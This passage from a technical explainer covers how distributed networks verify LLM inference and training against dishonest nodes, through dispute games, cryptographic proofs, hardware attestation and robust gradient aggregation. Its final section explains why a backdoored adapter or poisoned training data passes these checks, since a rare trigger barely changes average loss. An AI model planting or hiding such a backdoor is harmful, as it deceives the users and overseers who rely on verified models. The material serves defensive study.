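The larger overhead comes from Verde's requirement for exact agreement. If two honest providers' GPUs rounded differently, the referee would find one of them at fault. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of addition in every operation. On an RTX 3090, a gaming card, it made large matrix multiplications take 60% to 70% longer. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an 80-gigabyte A100, generating text took 98% longer and LoRA fine-tuning 126% longer. Two providers, each taking about twice as long,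 use about four times the GPU time of one ordinary run.

These tests used 32-bit numbers, so an 8-billion-weight model takes up 32 gigabytes, more than an RTX 3090 can hold. The library also guarantees identical results only when each provider runs the program on a single GPU. Arun and colleagues leave support for models split across several machines to future work, so the published version doesn't cover the case Petals was built for.

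### TAO: disputes that allow for rounding

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) keeps the search but drops the requirement for identical bits. A provider runs the model on ordinary GPU software and publishes a commitment to the result. If nobody objects within a set time, the result becomes final. Anyone who reruns the request and finds too large a difference can open a dispute. The provider then divides the calculation into parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each, and the challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the tolerance. They repeat this on the chosen part until one operation is left.

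The system has two tolerances for that operation. One is a limit on rounding error derived from the standard for floating-point arithmetic. For a sum of *n* numbers, the calculated result can be off by at most

$$\frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|,$$

where *u* is the largest relative error of a single rounding, $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers. For 4,096 numbers this is about 0.024% of the sum of their sizes. Real errors partly cancel, so Yao and colleagues use a version that assumes the roundings are independent. It is sixteen times tighter in this example and holds with a probability of at least 99.93%.

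The other tolerance comes from measurement. The group ran each model on four types of GPU, recorded how much each operation's results differed between them, and tripled the largest differences. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. If a result is within the theoretical limit but outside the measured tolerance, a small committee recomputes the operation and votes. TAO therefore assumes that most of the committee is honest, but its members only have to run one operation. The challenger needs about as much computing power as the provider.

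The tested models had 1,000 to 5,000 operations, and with halving a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds. Dividing the calculation into twelve parts each time reduced that to about three. During a dispute, the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much arithmetic as one pass through the model, on top of the rerun that led to the dispute. The settings TAO needs slowed ordinary use by 0.3% and took no extra memory. For a long answer, the parties first have to find the token at which they diverged, which takes up to nine more rounds of halving for 500 tokens.

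Yao and colleagues contrast TAO with replication, which permanently doubles or triples the work. But TAO avoids that extra work only if few answers are rerun, and a provider that cheats once will then probably go undetected, as with any spot-check.

The group simulated providers that tried to change a model's output without exceeding the measured tolerances, and none succeeded. Up to 2.4% of attempts on an 8-billion-weight model succeeded when only the tighter theoretical limits applied. The measured tolerances caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. However, the tests used 32-bit arithmetic, in which honest machines differ much less than in the 16-bit formats common for language models. A new GPU type or software version can also produce rounding differences outside the measured range, so the network has to repeat the measurements or risk disputes against honest nodes.

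A tolerance also weakens the search. If the first deviation is small enough to count as agreement, the search moves past it and may end on a later operation that the provider computed correctly from an input both sides had accepted. The committee would then clear the provider.

### When every stage passes and the answer is wrong

It seems natural that if every layer is right to within a small tolerance, the final output must be nearly right too. The general bound on how errors spread shows why this doesn't follow. Treat each layer as a stage, and let $e_j$ be the distance between the actual activations after layer *j* and those of the clean chain. This distance has two sources. One is the new error made in layer *j*, which the check limits to $\varepsilon_j$. The other is the earlier error, which the layer can enlarge by a factor of up to $L_j$. So

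$$e_j \le L_j\,e_{j-1}+\varepsilon_j,$$

and after *n* layers, starting from a correct input,

$$e_n \le \sum_{j=1}^{n}\varepsilon_j\,L_{j+1}L_{j+2}\cdots L_n.$$

If no layer enlarges the errors it receives, the errors from 60 layers add up to at most 60 times the tolerance for a single layer. If each layer can enlarge them by 10%, an error that passes through 60 layers can grow by a factor of $1.1^{60}$, or about 300. When every layer also adds an error of its own, the total can reach about 3,000 times the tolerance.

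This is an upper limit, and honest machines usually stay well below it. Yao and colleagues found that the differences between GPUs stayed roughly constant from a model's first operations to its last, apart from a few spikes. But they measured accidental errors, which tend to point in unrelated directions, while a dishonest node can choose the direction of its errors.

Zamir (2026), in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, proved that passing such a check at every layer doesn't guarantee an accurate final output. For any network of a standard type, there is another that gives the same outputs when computed exactly, but whose final output can be moved to any value within a fixed range by errors that pass every check. The theorem concerns specially constructed networks, so it doesn't prove that BLOOM or Llama is this fragile. But tests of a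 model's ordinary answers couldn't tell the two networks apart, which matters if the model comes from a stranger. A general guarantee needs either some knowledge of how errors spread through the particular model or a tolerance of zero, as in Verde, where only one chain of results can pass.

*The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that deviations within accepted tolerances could ruin the answers of models split across several machines, and that current checks often missed these deviations or failed to identify their source.

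The proposed remedy is to check each stage on the input it actually received, which makes it less likely that an honest node is blamed for an error made upstream. The network would then have to store full activations instead of fingerprints. A dishonest node still passes this check if its own deviation is within the tolerance, so the verifier may detect a wrong answer without identifying a node to exclude.

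## Proving that a computation was done correctly

A cryptographic proof lets a client check an answer exactly, without a tolerance, a second node or a rerun of the model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the node's claim as

$$y = F(W, x, r),$$

where *y* is the answer, *F* the model's calculation, *W* the weights, *x* the prompt, and *r* a seed for the random choice of tokens, which the node doesn't get to pick. The parties then do the following:

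1. Someone computes a commitment to the weights and publishes it. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment and confirm that it belongs to the right model.
2. The node runs the model and returns the answer.
3. The node uses its record of the calculation to build a proof that the committed weights turn this prompt and seed into this answer.
4. The client checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt, the seed and the answer. It doesn't need the weights.

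A node with a false answer can pass only by luck. Solberg puts the error probability of the Sable system at $2^{-103}$, about one in $10^{31}$. Some proofs are also "zero-knowledge", meaning a verifier learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true. This matters to a company with a secret model. Zero-knowledge proofs don't hide the prompt from the node, which has to read it to answer.

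The drawback is the extra work for the node. How much extra depends heavily on the kind of calculation.

### A volunteer project that switched to proofs

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) has looked for primes of the form *N* = 2<sup>*p*</sup> − 1 since 1996. For most of that time a second volunteer repeated every test, because a single error in days or weeks of arithmetic could hide a prime.

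The test that GIMPS now uses starts with 3 and squares it *p* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *N* each time. If *N* is prime, the final remainder is the same as when 9 is divided by *N*. For example, with *p* = 3 and *N* = 7, the numbers are 3, 2, 4 and 2, and dividing 9 by 7 also leaves 2.

In September 2020, GIMPS introduced proofs for this test, using a method that the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak had published in 2018. Suppose a volunteer claims that *T* squarings turn *x* into *y*. The volunteer also hands over *m*, the number reached halfway. There are now two claims about *T*/2 squarings each: *x* leads to *m*, and *m* leads to *y*. The verifier picks a random number *r* and merges them into one claim, that *T*/2 squarings turn *x′* into *y′*, where

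$$x' = x^r m, \qquad y' = m^r y.$$

This works because squaring a product gives the same result as squaring the factors and then multiplying them. The merged claim is true if both original claims are true, and nearly always false if one of them is false.

Each merger halves the work that remains. A typical GIMPS proof uses eight mergers, which leaves 1/256 of the squarings, or about 0.4%, for another volunteer to carry out. For the prime that GIMPS found in October 2024, where *p* is 136,279,841, that is about 532,000 squarings instead of 136 million. The first volunteer's computer must store 256 intermediate results, totaling 4.4 gigabytes, during the test. Running a thousand tests and fully double-checking them takes as much computation as two thousand tests, but proofs reduce this to about 1,004, plus a little for building the proofs.

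The older Lucas–Lehmer test subtracts 2 after every squaring, so the rule about products doesn't apply and the claims don't merge this way. GIMPS stopped handing out first-time Lucas–Lehmer tests in April 2021, though volunteers still double-check old results.

GIMPS's proofs could take so little computation because its test repeats a single operation on whole numbers and never rounds. In a language model, every layer has different weights, and steps such as exponentials come between the multiplications. So a proof can't merge the first half of the layers with the second in the same way, and must handle each kind of operation separately.

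### Checking a matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and checking a large multiplication takes much less work than doing it. Suppose a node has to multiply

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and returns}\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry should be 50. To check the product, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, writes them as a column *r*, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. *Br* is (28, 38), so *A*(*Br*) is (104, 236). But *Cr* is (104, 239), so the verifier rejects the product.

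The verifier only multiplies matrices by columns, which takes 3*n*² multiplications for matrices with *n* rows and columns. The textbook method of computing the product takes *n*³. At BLOOM's width of 14,336, the check takes almost 4,800 times fewer multiplications. A false product passes only if the random numbers cancel the error, as a 0 in place of the 3 would have done here. If the verifier draws each number from *p* possible values, where *p* is prime, and calculates modulo *p*, the chance of a false product passing is at most 1/*p*. The verifier must draw the numbers after the node has committed to *C*.

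This check alone wouldn't help a Petals client, which can't hold the weight matrices. It also saves no work when a node generates one token at a time, because each layer then multiplies its weights by a single column. Proof systems therefore usually work on the finished text, where the lists for all the tokens form a matrix. They leave nearly all of the remaining arithmetic to the node.

They do this with the sum-check protocol. If the verifier combines the rows of the product with random weights as well as the columns, the whole matrix shrinks to one number, which is a sum of products. A small example of such a sum is

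$$1\cdot5+2\cdot6+3\cdot7+4\cdot8=70.$$

The protocol writes the two lists as formulas,

$$a(x,y)=1+2x+y,\qquad b(x,y)=5+2x+y.$$

Setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1 gives back the four entries of each list. If *f* is the product of *a* and *b*, the node's claim is that the four values of *f* add up to 70. The check then takes two rounds:

1. The node sends the formula $g(x)=f(x,0)+f(x,1)=17+28x+8x^2$. The client confirms that $g(0)+g(1)=17+53=70$.
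2. The client picks a random *x*, say 3, and calculates $g(3)=173$. The node sends $h(y)=f(3,y)=77+18y+y^2$, and the client confirms that $h(0)+h(1)=77+96=173$.

Finally, the client picks a random *y*, say 5, and calculates $h(5)=192$. This must equal $a(3,5)\cdot b(3,5)$, which is 12 · 16. The node proves these two values from its commitments to the lists, so the client never needs the lists themselves.

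If the node had claimed 71, it would have had to send a false *g*. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so a random *x* almost certainly leaves the node with another false claim to defend in the next round. The false claim in the last round will then contradict the commitments. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 16,384 terms takes 14 rounds. In practice, the random numbers usually come from a hash of everything the node has already sent, which lets it write the whole proof without waiting for a client.

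In *Range-Arithmetic* (Rahimi and Khalaj, 2025), the node's work to prove a multiplication of two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows with *n*³, as it does for the multiplication itself. The verifier's work grows with *n*², and the data they exchange grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

### Rounding, exponentials and whole numbers

These methods handle only addition and multiplication of whole numbers, but a language model calculates with fractions, so someone first has to convert the model to use whole numbers. If the converted model keeps two decimal places, 1.25 × 1.37 becomes 125 × 137 = 17,125. The model then has to drop the last two digits to get 171, which stands for 1.71.

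Dropping digits is neither addition nor multiplication, so the node also supplies the remainder and proves two things: that

$$17{,}125=171\cdot100+25,$$

and that the remainder is between 0 and 99. Without the second part, it could claim 170 with a remainder of 125. A layer produces thousands of numbers per token, and most of them need a check of this kind.

Other steps need similar treatment. ReLU, which many neural networks use, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the node has to prove which numbers are negative. Rahimi and Khalaj prove both rounding and ReLU by showing that certain numbers lie within a range. Other systems use lookup tables, where the node proves that each input-output pair appears in a table the client knows.

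Softmax, the step that turns attention scores into shares adding up to 1, needs an exponential for every pair of tokens it compares. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving training, softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time with 512 tokens and models of a little over a billion weights. The linear projections, feed-forward multiplications and output head took only 4.1 to 6.0 seconds in total. According to Solberg, a proof for 16,384 tokens on the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5-32B involves about 700 billion lookups.

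Proof systems also keep only the remainders after division by a large prime. If the prime were 7, a node could pass off 15 as 1, because both leave the same remainder. The proof must therefore also rule out numbers that exceed the prime. Sable's prime is about two billion, and the sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about a quarter of that.

Conversion also changes the model's behaviour. When Lim and Yong first converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, they used only 12 bits for the values passed between layers, and the model wrote nonsense. With about 24 bits, its most likely token matched the original model's at 85% of positions in a test text. Solberg reports a match of 86.3% for Qwen2.5-32B, and conversion made that model's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, 8.3% worse.

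Different tokens aren't necessarily worse. Two converted Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the proof covers only the converted model, so a network can prove its answers only if it serves that version to users. With the converted model, honest machines no longer disagree. In Sable, every operation has exactly one correct result, so it doesn't permit the small errors allowed in Zamir's theorem. Lim and Yong's system still allows a small range of results in one type of step.

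### What it costs to prove a whole answer

Until recently, published systems proved only a single token or parts of a model. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the first efficient system for proving every token of an answer. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At these speeds, proving a 500-token answer takes about three minutes for GPT-2 and six for Gemma 3. Splitting the proving among several machines raised the top speed to 1,855 tokens a minute and reduced the memory each machine needed. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and BLOOM has about 1,400 times as many weights as the smallest version of GPT-2.

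Proofs reached much larger models in 2026. Sable, which Solberg published in November, proves 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds with one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The proof covers every generated token, the sampling and where the answer stops. It is 135 megabytes and isn't zero-knowledge. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and needs up to 188 gigabytes of main memory. At public GPU prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

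The same month, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, whose proofs do hide the weights. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, one H100 proves about 111 tokens a second when it works on 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together, and each proof is about 19 megabytes. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

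FlashProve's speed needs context because its default proof confirms only one token, the most likely one after the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but with a looser test than whether each token was the most likely one. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and an answer that the node cuts short still passes. This account comes from Solberg, who built the competing system, Sable, but he also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs than Sable's and a computer-checked security proof of its protocol, which Sable lacks.

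The start-up Attestable announced a third system in August 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that it runs the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 at 53 tokens a second on one H100, and that checks take well under a second. It also notes that Attestable hadn't named its proof method or released what others would need to repeat the test, so these figures are weaker evidence than Solberg's, whose code is public.

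These methods are a poor fit for volunteers. Replication doubles the network's work, while a full proof multiplies it by between 40 and 95. A volunteer with an 8-gigabyte gaming card has neither the GPU nor the main memory that Sable used. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, which resembles the way Petals divides a model, and each proof is smaller than 4 kilobytes. But its measurements of complete layers only go up to a width of 128, while BLOOM has a width of 14,336.

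Unlike replication, a full proof holds even if every other node in the network is dishonest, because the client relies only on the mathematics and on having the right commitment.

### Cheaper proofs that check less

A node can avoid most of the proving work by proving only part of the calculation, as Lim and Yong do with exact proofs for a random sample of chunks. On TinyLlama, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all of them. Proving twelve requests together took 182 seconds, less than twice as long as proving one. But all twelve requests share one sample, so if it misses the false chunks, they go undetected in every request.

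Their test with Llama-2-70B was far from practical. Before the 21 minutes of proving, the converted model had to run for 13.5 hours on a server's ordinary processors, for a text limited to eight tokens. Preparing the model took another 5.4 hours, though a provider has to do that only once.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) has a verifier recompute a sample of the node's work instead of proving any arithmetic cryptographically. The node commits to the activations of every layer. The verifier then selects some layers, asks for a few activations and their inputs, and recomputes those activations from the weights, allowing for a small error. It prioritizes layers where a change would affect the output most, but sometimes selects layers at random, because a node that could predict the selection could cheat on the others.

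The method added 98.6 milliseconds to a run of about ten seconds for Llama-2-13B on an A100, and checking took 12 milliseconds without a GPU. It detected 96% of simulated attacks, which included added noise and altered prompts. TOPLOC detected 83% in the same comparison. zkLLM, an older system that proves every operation, detected all of them but took 803 seconds per proof. The 96% rate depends on the mix of attacks in the test, and a node that alters only a few activations could escape detection far more than 4% of the time.

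*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) checks random paths through the network instead. The node again commits to all its activations. The client picks one number in the output, asks for all the numbers in the previous layer that went into it, and uses them with the correct weights to recompute the number it picked. It then picks one of those inputs and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt.

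Checking isolated numbers would be less effective, because the group found that false traces usually deviate only in the later layers. A path has to pass through those layers and ends at an input the node can't change. In tests with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check always detected a substitute model that behaved very differently from the right one. Several attempts to forge a passing trace also failed. Generating a proof took milliseconds.

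The guarantee is statistical, because it depends on how neural networks behaved in these experiments. It also covers less than a full proof does. The formal argument applies to a server that uses a substantially different model, but not to a node that makes one small change to an otherwise honest calculation.

The table compares the systems with published times for both proving and checking:

| System | Model and hardware | Proving | Checking | Guarantee |
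|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds | Full |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | Full |
| Sampled layerwise proofs | Llama-2-70B, server with 2 terabytes of memory | 21 minutes for 5 of 163 chunks | 46 seconds | Sampled |
| TensorCommitments | Llama-2-13B, one A100 | 98.6 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds | Sampled and statistical |

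### Hardware attestation

Some processors can certify what they are running, which avoids nearly all of this work. They have a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment, in which the machine's operating system can't read or change a program's data. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the software when a program starts and signs the hash with that key, and the client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

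Hardware attestation certifies that a genuine chip loaded particular software in protected mode. If that software checks the hash of the weights before using them, the client also has evidence of which model was used. Attestation does not prove that the arithmetic was correct, so the client has to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip well and that the chip's key has stayed secret.

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) proposes a design that uses H100 GPUs in protected mode. In simulations, a network using this design reached 99% of the throughput of centralised systems. The design also adds a dispute period and random cryptographic proofs, because an attacker may be able to learn a chip's secrets from side effects such as timing or power use.

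Most volunteers lack the hardware for the protected mode. Nvidia offers it on data-centre GPUs such as the H100 and on some recent professional cards, but not on its GeForce gaming cards. The GPU also needs a server processor with its own protected mode.

An even bigger obstacle is that volunteers keep their machines at home, which gives the people the client doesn't trust unlimited physical access. According to noze, Nvidia's paper on the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the protection covers. Data centres make such attacks difficult with guards and locked doors. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University carried out a physical attack with equipment that cost less than $1,000 and extracted signing keys from protected server processors. They could then produce false attestations, including for work on Nvidia GPUs that ran without protection.

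Attestation can still stop a volunteer who only wants to save effort by running a smaller model. It is less reliable against an owner who is willing to open the machine, because the client's only evidence is the manufacturer's signature, which may have been made with a stolen key.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a full proof shows only that the committed weights produced the answer. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a provider that keeps its weights secret and claims to run a large model. The model has the advertised architecture and number of weights, but running it takes only as much computation as running a much smaller one. The proof is valid because the answer does follow from those weights, but the customer may be paying for computation that the provider never did.

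With a public model such as BLOOM, a client can rule this out by comparing the provider's commitment with one computed from the published weights. This check isn't possible for a private model, such as a customised one that a Gaia node doesn't publish.

Public weights can still be harmful. If an adapter contains a backdoor, the proof of an answer is valid even when the trigger activates the hidden behaviour.

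## Combining training updates when some may be false

Proofs and recomputation check a node's result against a single correct result, which often doesn't exist when many nodes train a model together. In federated learning, each node trains on its own examples, so honest updates differ and nobody else can recompute them. Each update is a list of changes to the same weights, and the network can only check an update by comparing it with the others.

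The usual way to combine updates is to average them. If *n* nodes send gradients $g_1$ to $g_n$, the weights *w* change by

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i,$$

where η sets the size of the step. Every node starts the next round from the new weights.

Suppose four honest nodes send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for the same weight, and a fifth sends a false value of 100. The mean is 20.8, about twenty times the honest values. The median, the middle value when the numbers are sorted, is 1.0. If the false value were 1,000, the mean would rise to 200.8 and the median would still be 1.0. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) cites a proof that no linear rule, such as an average, can withstand even one faulty node.

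### Four replacements for the average

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately, so it can produce an update that no node sent. If three honest nodes send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but the median is (0, 0, 0) and the model does not change in that round.

The trimmed mean drops extreme values for each weight and averages the rest. In the version that Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy describe, it averages the values closest to the median. In the example, the four closest values have an average of 1.0. This rule uses more of the honest nodes' work than the median does, but someone has to decide how many values to drop.

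Krum selects one complete update. Assuming that at most *q* of the *n* updates are false, it adds up each update's squared distances to its *n* − *q* − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. With updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, and *q* = 1, the total over the two nearest neighbours is 0.01 for each 1.0, 0.02 for 0.9 and 1.1, and about 19,600 for 100, so Krum picks 1.0. In a model with millions of weights, however, a harmful change to a single weight barely affects the distance. Krum's designers later acknowledged this weakness and proposed another rule, Bulyan, but it tolerates at most (*n* − 3)/4 false updates, or 24 out of 100.

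Centred clipping limits how far any update can pull the result. It looks for a point *x* at which the pulls cancel out:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-x)\,\min\!\left\{1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i-x\rVert}\right\}=0.$$

An update within a distance τ of *x* counts with its full difference, and one further away counts as if it were at distance τ. In the example, the result is 1.25 when τ is 1, 3.5 when τ is 10, and the ordinary mean of 20.8 when there is no limit. A smaller τ gives more protection against false updates, but it also reduces the influence of unusual honest updates.

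The methods also differ in the amount of computation they need. The median and the trimmed mean rank *n* values for every weight. Centred clipping takes several passes over the updates until *x* settles. Krum compares every pair of updates, which is 45 pairs for 10 nodes and about 500,000 for 1,000.

### What the rules guarantee

Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *Giskard*, state a guarantee that covers the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Suppose *f* of the *n* updates are false, where *f* is less than half of *n*. Let *S* be the set of honest updates and $\bar g_S$ their mean. Then the output *F* satisfies

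$$\lVert F-\bar g_S\rVert^2\le\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert g_i-\bar g_S\rVert^2,$$

whatever the false nodes send. The right-hand side is the honest updates' average squared distance from their own mean, multiplied by a constant κ. In the example, that average squared distance is 0.005. The median has no error at all, while the plain mean has a squared error of 392, which grows without limit as the false value grows.

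None of these rules can tolerate half or more of the nodes being false, and each has its own conditions. The trimmed mean has to drop enough values to remove the false ones. Krum needs slightly more than a bare majority of honest nodes. If *q* false nodes all send the same update, each has *q* − 1 neighbours at distance zero, so Krum must count at least *q* neighbours to include an honest one in the total. This requires *n* to be at least 2*q* + 2. Centred clipping doesn't need an estimate of *q*, but its protection depends on a suitable τ.

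The rules are also designed for updates that all arrive in one place. Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, tested them in a simulated network of ten honest nodes and two dishonest ones. The network had no server, each pair of nodes had a 70% chance of being connected, and each node combined only its neighbours' models. The coordinate-wise median and Krum performed poorly. Because nodes received different sets of models, their own models could drift apart, which can happen even when every node is honest. A new rule, which repeatedly discarded the model furthest from a weighted average, did better.

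### Why honest updates can look false

The guarantee weakens as the honest updates become less similar. Suppose nine volunteers train an adapter on English text and a tenth trains it on Finnish. The tenth volunteer's updates change weights that the others leave almost alone, so taking the median discards them and Krum is unlikely ever to pick them. If the network loosens its rule to include the Finnish updates, it can also let in false updates that are equally far from the others. Averaging the updates in small random groups before applying the rule partly helps, because it makes the inputs more alike.

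Honest updates differ even when all nodes use the same data, because each gradient comes from a small random batch of examples. A node can hide a small bias in this variation and repeat it for thousands of rounds. The four rules, used on their own, don't use any record of who sent which update in earlier rounds. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that rules of this kind can't get training arbitrarily close to the right solution, and a similar result for nodes with different data.

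Past behaviour helps because random variation cancels out over time and a constant bias doesn't. In a method called momentum, each node sends a running average of its gradients, for example

$$m_t=0.9\,m_{t-1}+0.1\,g_t.$$

If a node's gradients vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their running average has a standard deviation of 0.23. A constant bias of 0.5 is much easier to notice after averaging, because it goes from half a standard deviation to more than two. Momentum doesn't help the Finnish volunteer, whose difference from the others is as constant as a deliberate bias.

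### Recomputing gradients on shared data

If all nodes use the same public data, one node can recompute another's gradient. The system can therefore give each batch of examples to several nodes and take a majority vote. Guaranteeing a correct result with *q* false nodes requires 2*q* + 1 copies of each batch, or 15 copies for seven false nodes. ByzShield uses fewer copies, so false nodes can still win some votes. It distributes the batches so that any group of nodes holds a majority of the copies for as few batches as possible, then takes the coordinate-wise median of the winning gradients. This reduced the share of corrupted gradients by an average of 36% compared with the best earlier method, but several nodes must still compute each gradient.

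Gorbunov and colleagues designed a cheaper method specifically for volunteers. They first released it in 2021. Two of the team, Alexander Borzunov and Max Ryabinin, later worked on Petals, but this method is for training in which every node has the whole model. It has no central server and no trusted nodes, and it assumes that fewer than half of the nodes are dishonest. Each training step goes as follows:

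1. A public random seed decides which examples each node must use. The node computes its gradient, splits it into as many parts as there are nodes, and publishes a hash of each part.
2. Each node collects one part from everybody, combines the versions by centred clipping, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result back.
3. The nodes jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or control. They use it to check the clipping. Each node publishes a single number for each part, calculated from its own clipped difference and a random direction. These numbers add up to zero if the node responsible for the part combined it correctly.
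4. The same random number appoints a few validators and assigns each of them another node. Instead of computing a new gradient, a validator recomputes the one that its assigned node has just submitted and compares the hashes.
5. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the other nodes repeat the calculation. They ban the accused node if its gradient was false and the validator if the accusation was.

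Clipping limits the damage a dishonest node can do in a single step, and the random checks limit how many steps it can cheat in before it is removed. Gorbunov and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the noise in the gradients, reaching a sufficiently accurate solution takes about as many steps with dishonest nodes as without them.

Some violations leave no evidence. For example, one node may claim to have sent a message that another claims not to have received. Either node can then have the other removed if it accepts removal itself. An honest node has no reason to do this to another honest node, so at least one of the two is dishonest. If 7 of 16 nodes are dishonest, removing one such pair leaves at most 6 of 14, a slightly smaller share.

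### How newcomers earn trust

Banning a volunteer does little if they can return under a new name, so Gorbunov and colleagues put newcomers on probation. A newcomer computes gradients like everyone else, but the network uses them only to test the newcomer. The newcomer becomes trusted after validators approve a set number of its gradients, and is banned if a single one is false or missing. The number of newcomers on probation can't exceed half the number of trusted nodes, and any other newcomers wait in a queue.

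This makes it pointless to split one GPU between several identities. Suppose its owner runs two identities and can compute an honest gradient for only one of them at each step, choosing the first with probability *p*. The expected number of identities that pass all *T* checks is

$$p^T+(1-p)^T.$$

When *p* is one half and *T* is 10, this is 0.002. An owner who puts all their computing power into one identity gets exactly one accepted. A party's influence therefore depends on its computing power, and using more names doesn't increase it.

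The scheme leaves a lot of work unused. With 64 nodes and four validators per step, a node needs about 160 steps to collect ten approvals. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest making probation long enough for the training to recover from an attack before the banned nodes can return. In their tests, a tenth of the total training time was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery. They call the scheme a heuristic, and their proofs don't cover it. Dishonest validators can approve one another without doing the work and use the time they save to support more identities. A party with more than half of the computing power can defeat the scheme.

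### Tests with nearly half the nodes dishonest

In the main test, 16 nodes trained an image classifier. Seven behaved honestly for the first 1,000 steps, then sent false gradients at every step until the others banned them. The researchers tried six kinds of false gradient, some enormous and others within the range of honest ones. With strong clipping and two validators, accuracy recovered quickly every time, and the network usually banned all seven nodes within 150 steps. One validator was enough against five of the six kinds. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and centred clipping without validators failed against most of the six kinds, and the coordinate-wise median didn't work even when every node was honest.

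When the seven nodes cheated only every tenth step, they lasted about ten times as long but did less harm at any one time, and a single validator was enough.

The team also trained ALBERT-large, a small language model. In the largest test, 31 of 64 machines were dishonest and each step had four validators. The network banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and training caught up with an undisturbed run after about 150 steps. The team ran this test once for each of two kinds of false gradient.

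The overhead was small. An average step with 16 nodes took 28.6 seconds, including 24 seconds of communication. The clipping calculations took up to 0.6 seconds on a CPU and about a tenth of that on a GPU. The amount of extra communication doesn't grow with the size of the model. Most of the overhead is the validators' time, which is one sixteenth of the network's computing with one validator and an eighth with two.

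These figures come from cloud machines with fast connections and the same type of GPU. Validators compare hashes, so honest nodes have to produce identical bits, which volunteers with different graphics cards often can't do. Every node needs room for the whole model, so the method doesn't apply directly to training split by layers. It also can't use private data, because a validator must be able to repeat any calculation.

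Giskard, the 2026 system by Touat and colleagues, addresses the privacy problem by finding the median through counting. In the five-number example, the nodes would first count how many values are at most 50. Four of the five are, so the median is 50 or less, and the next count is of values up to 25. Each count halves the range that could contain the median. A dishonest node can lie, but its lie changes each count by at most one. Small committees of nodes do the counting, using cryptography that hides the individual answers, and add random noise to the totals. The system tolerates just under a quarter of participants being dishonest, and the researchers tested it with up to a million simulated participants. It is about as robust as the ordinary coordinate-wise median, and it likewise gives honest nodes with unusual data little influence.

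### Why a backdoor can pass

All these methods protect the training objective, which is the model's average error on the training data. A backdoor need not raise that error noticeably. If a share *p* of texts contain the trigger, the average error is

$$L=(1-p)\,L_{\text{ordinary}}+p\,L_{\text{trigger}}.$$

When *p* is one in a million, the model can behave arbitrarily badly on the trigger with almost no effect on *L*. The change to the weights can also be small enough to fall within the differences between honest updates, and the guarantee permits changes of that size.

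A backdoor can also come from honest nodes. Volunteers often train on text from public collections, where somebody else may have planted examples that teach the hidden behaviour. The honest updates then all contain the backdoor, so a rule that reproduces their mean perfectly will reproduce the backdoor too. Recomputing the gradients doesn't reveal it, because they are correct for those examples. Recomputation would only expose a node that trained on examples other than the ones it was given.

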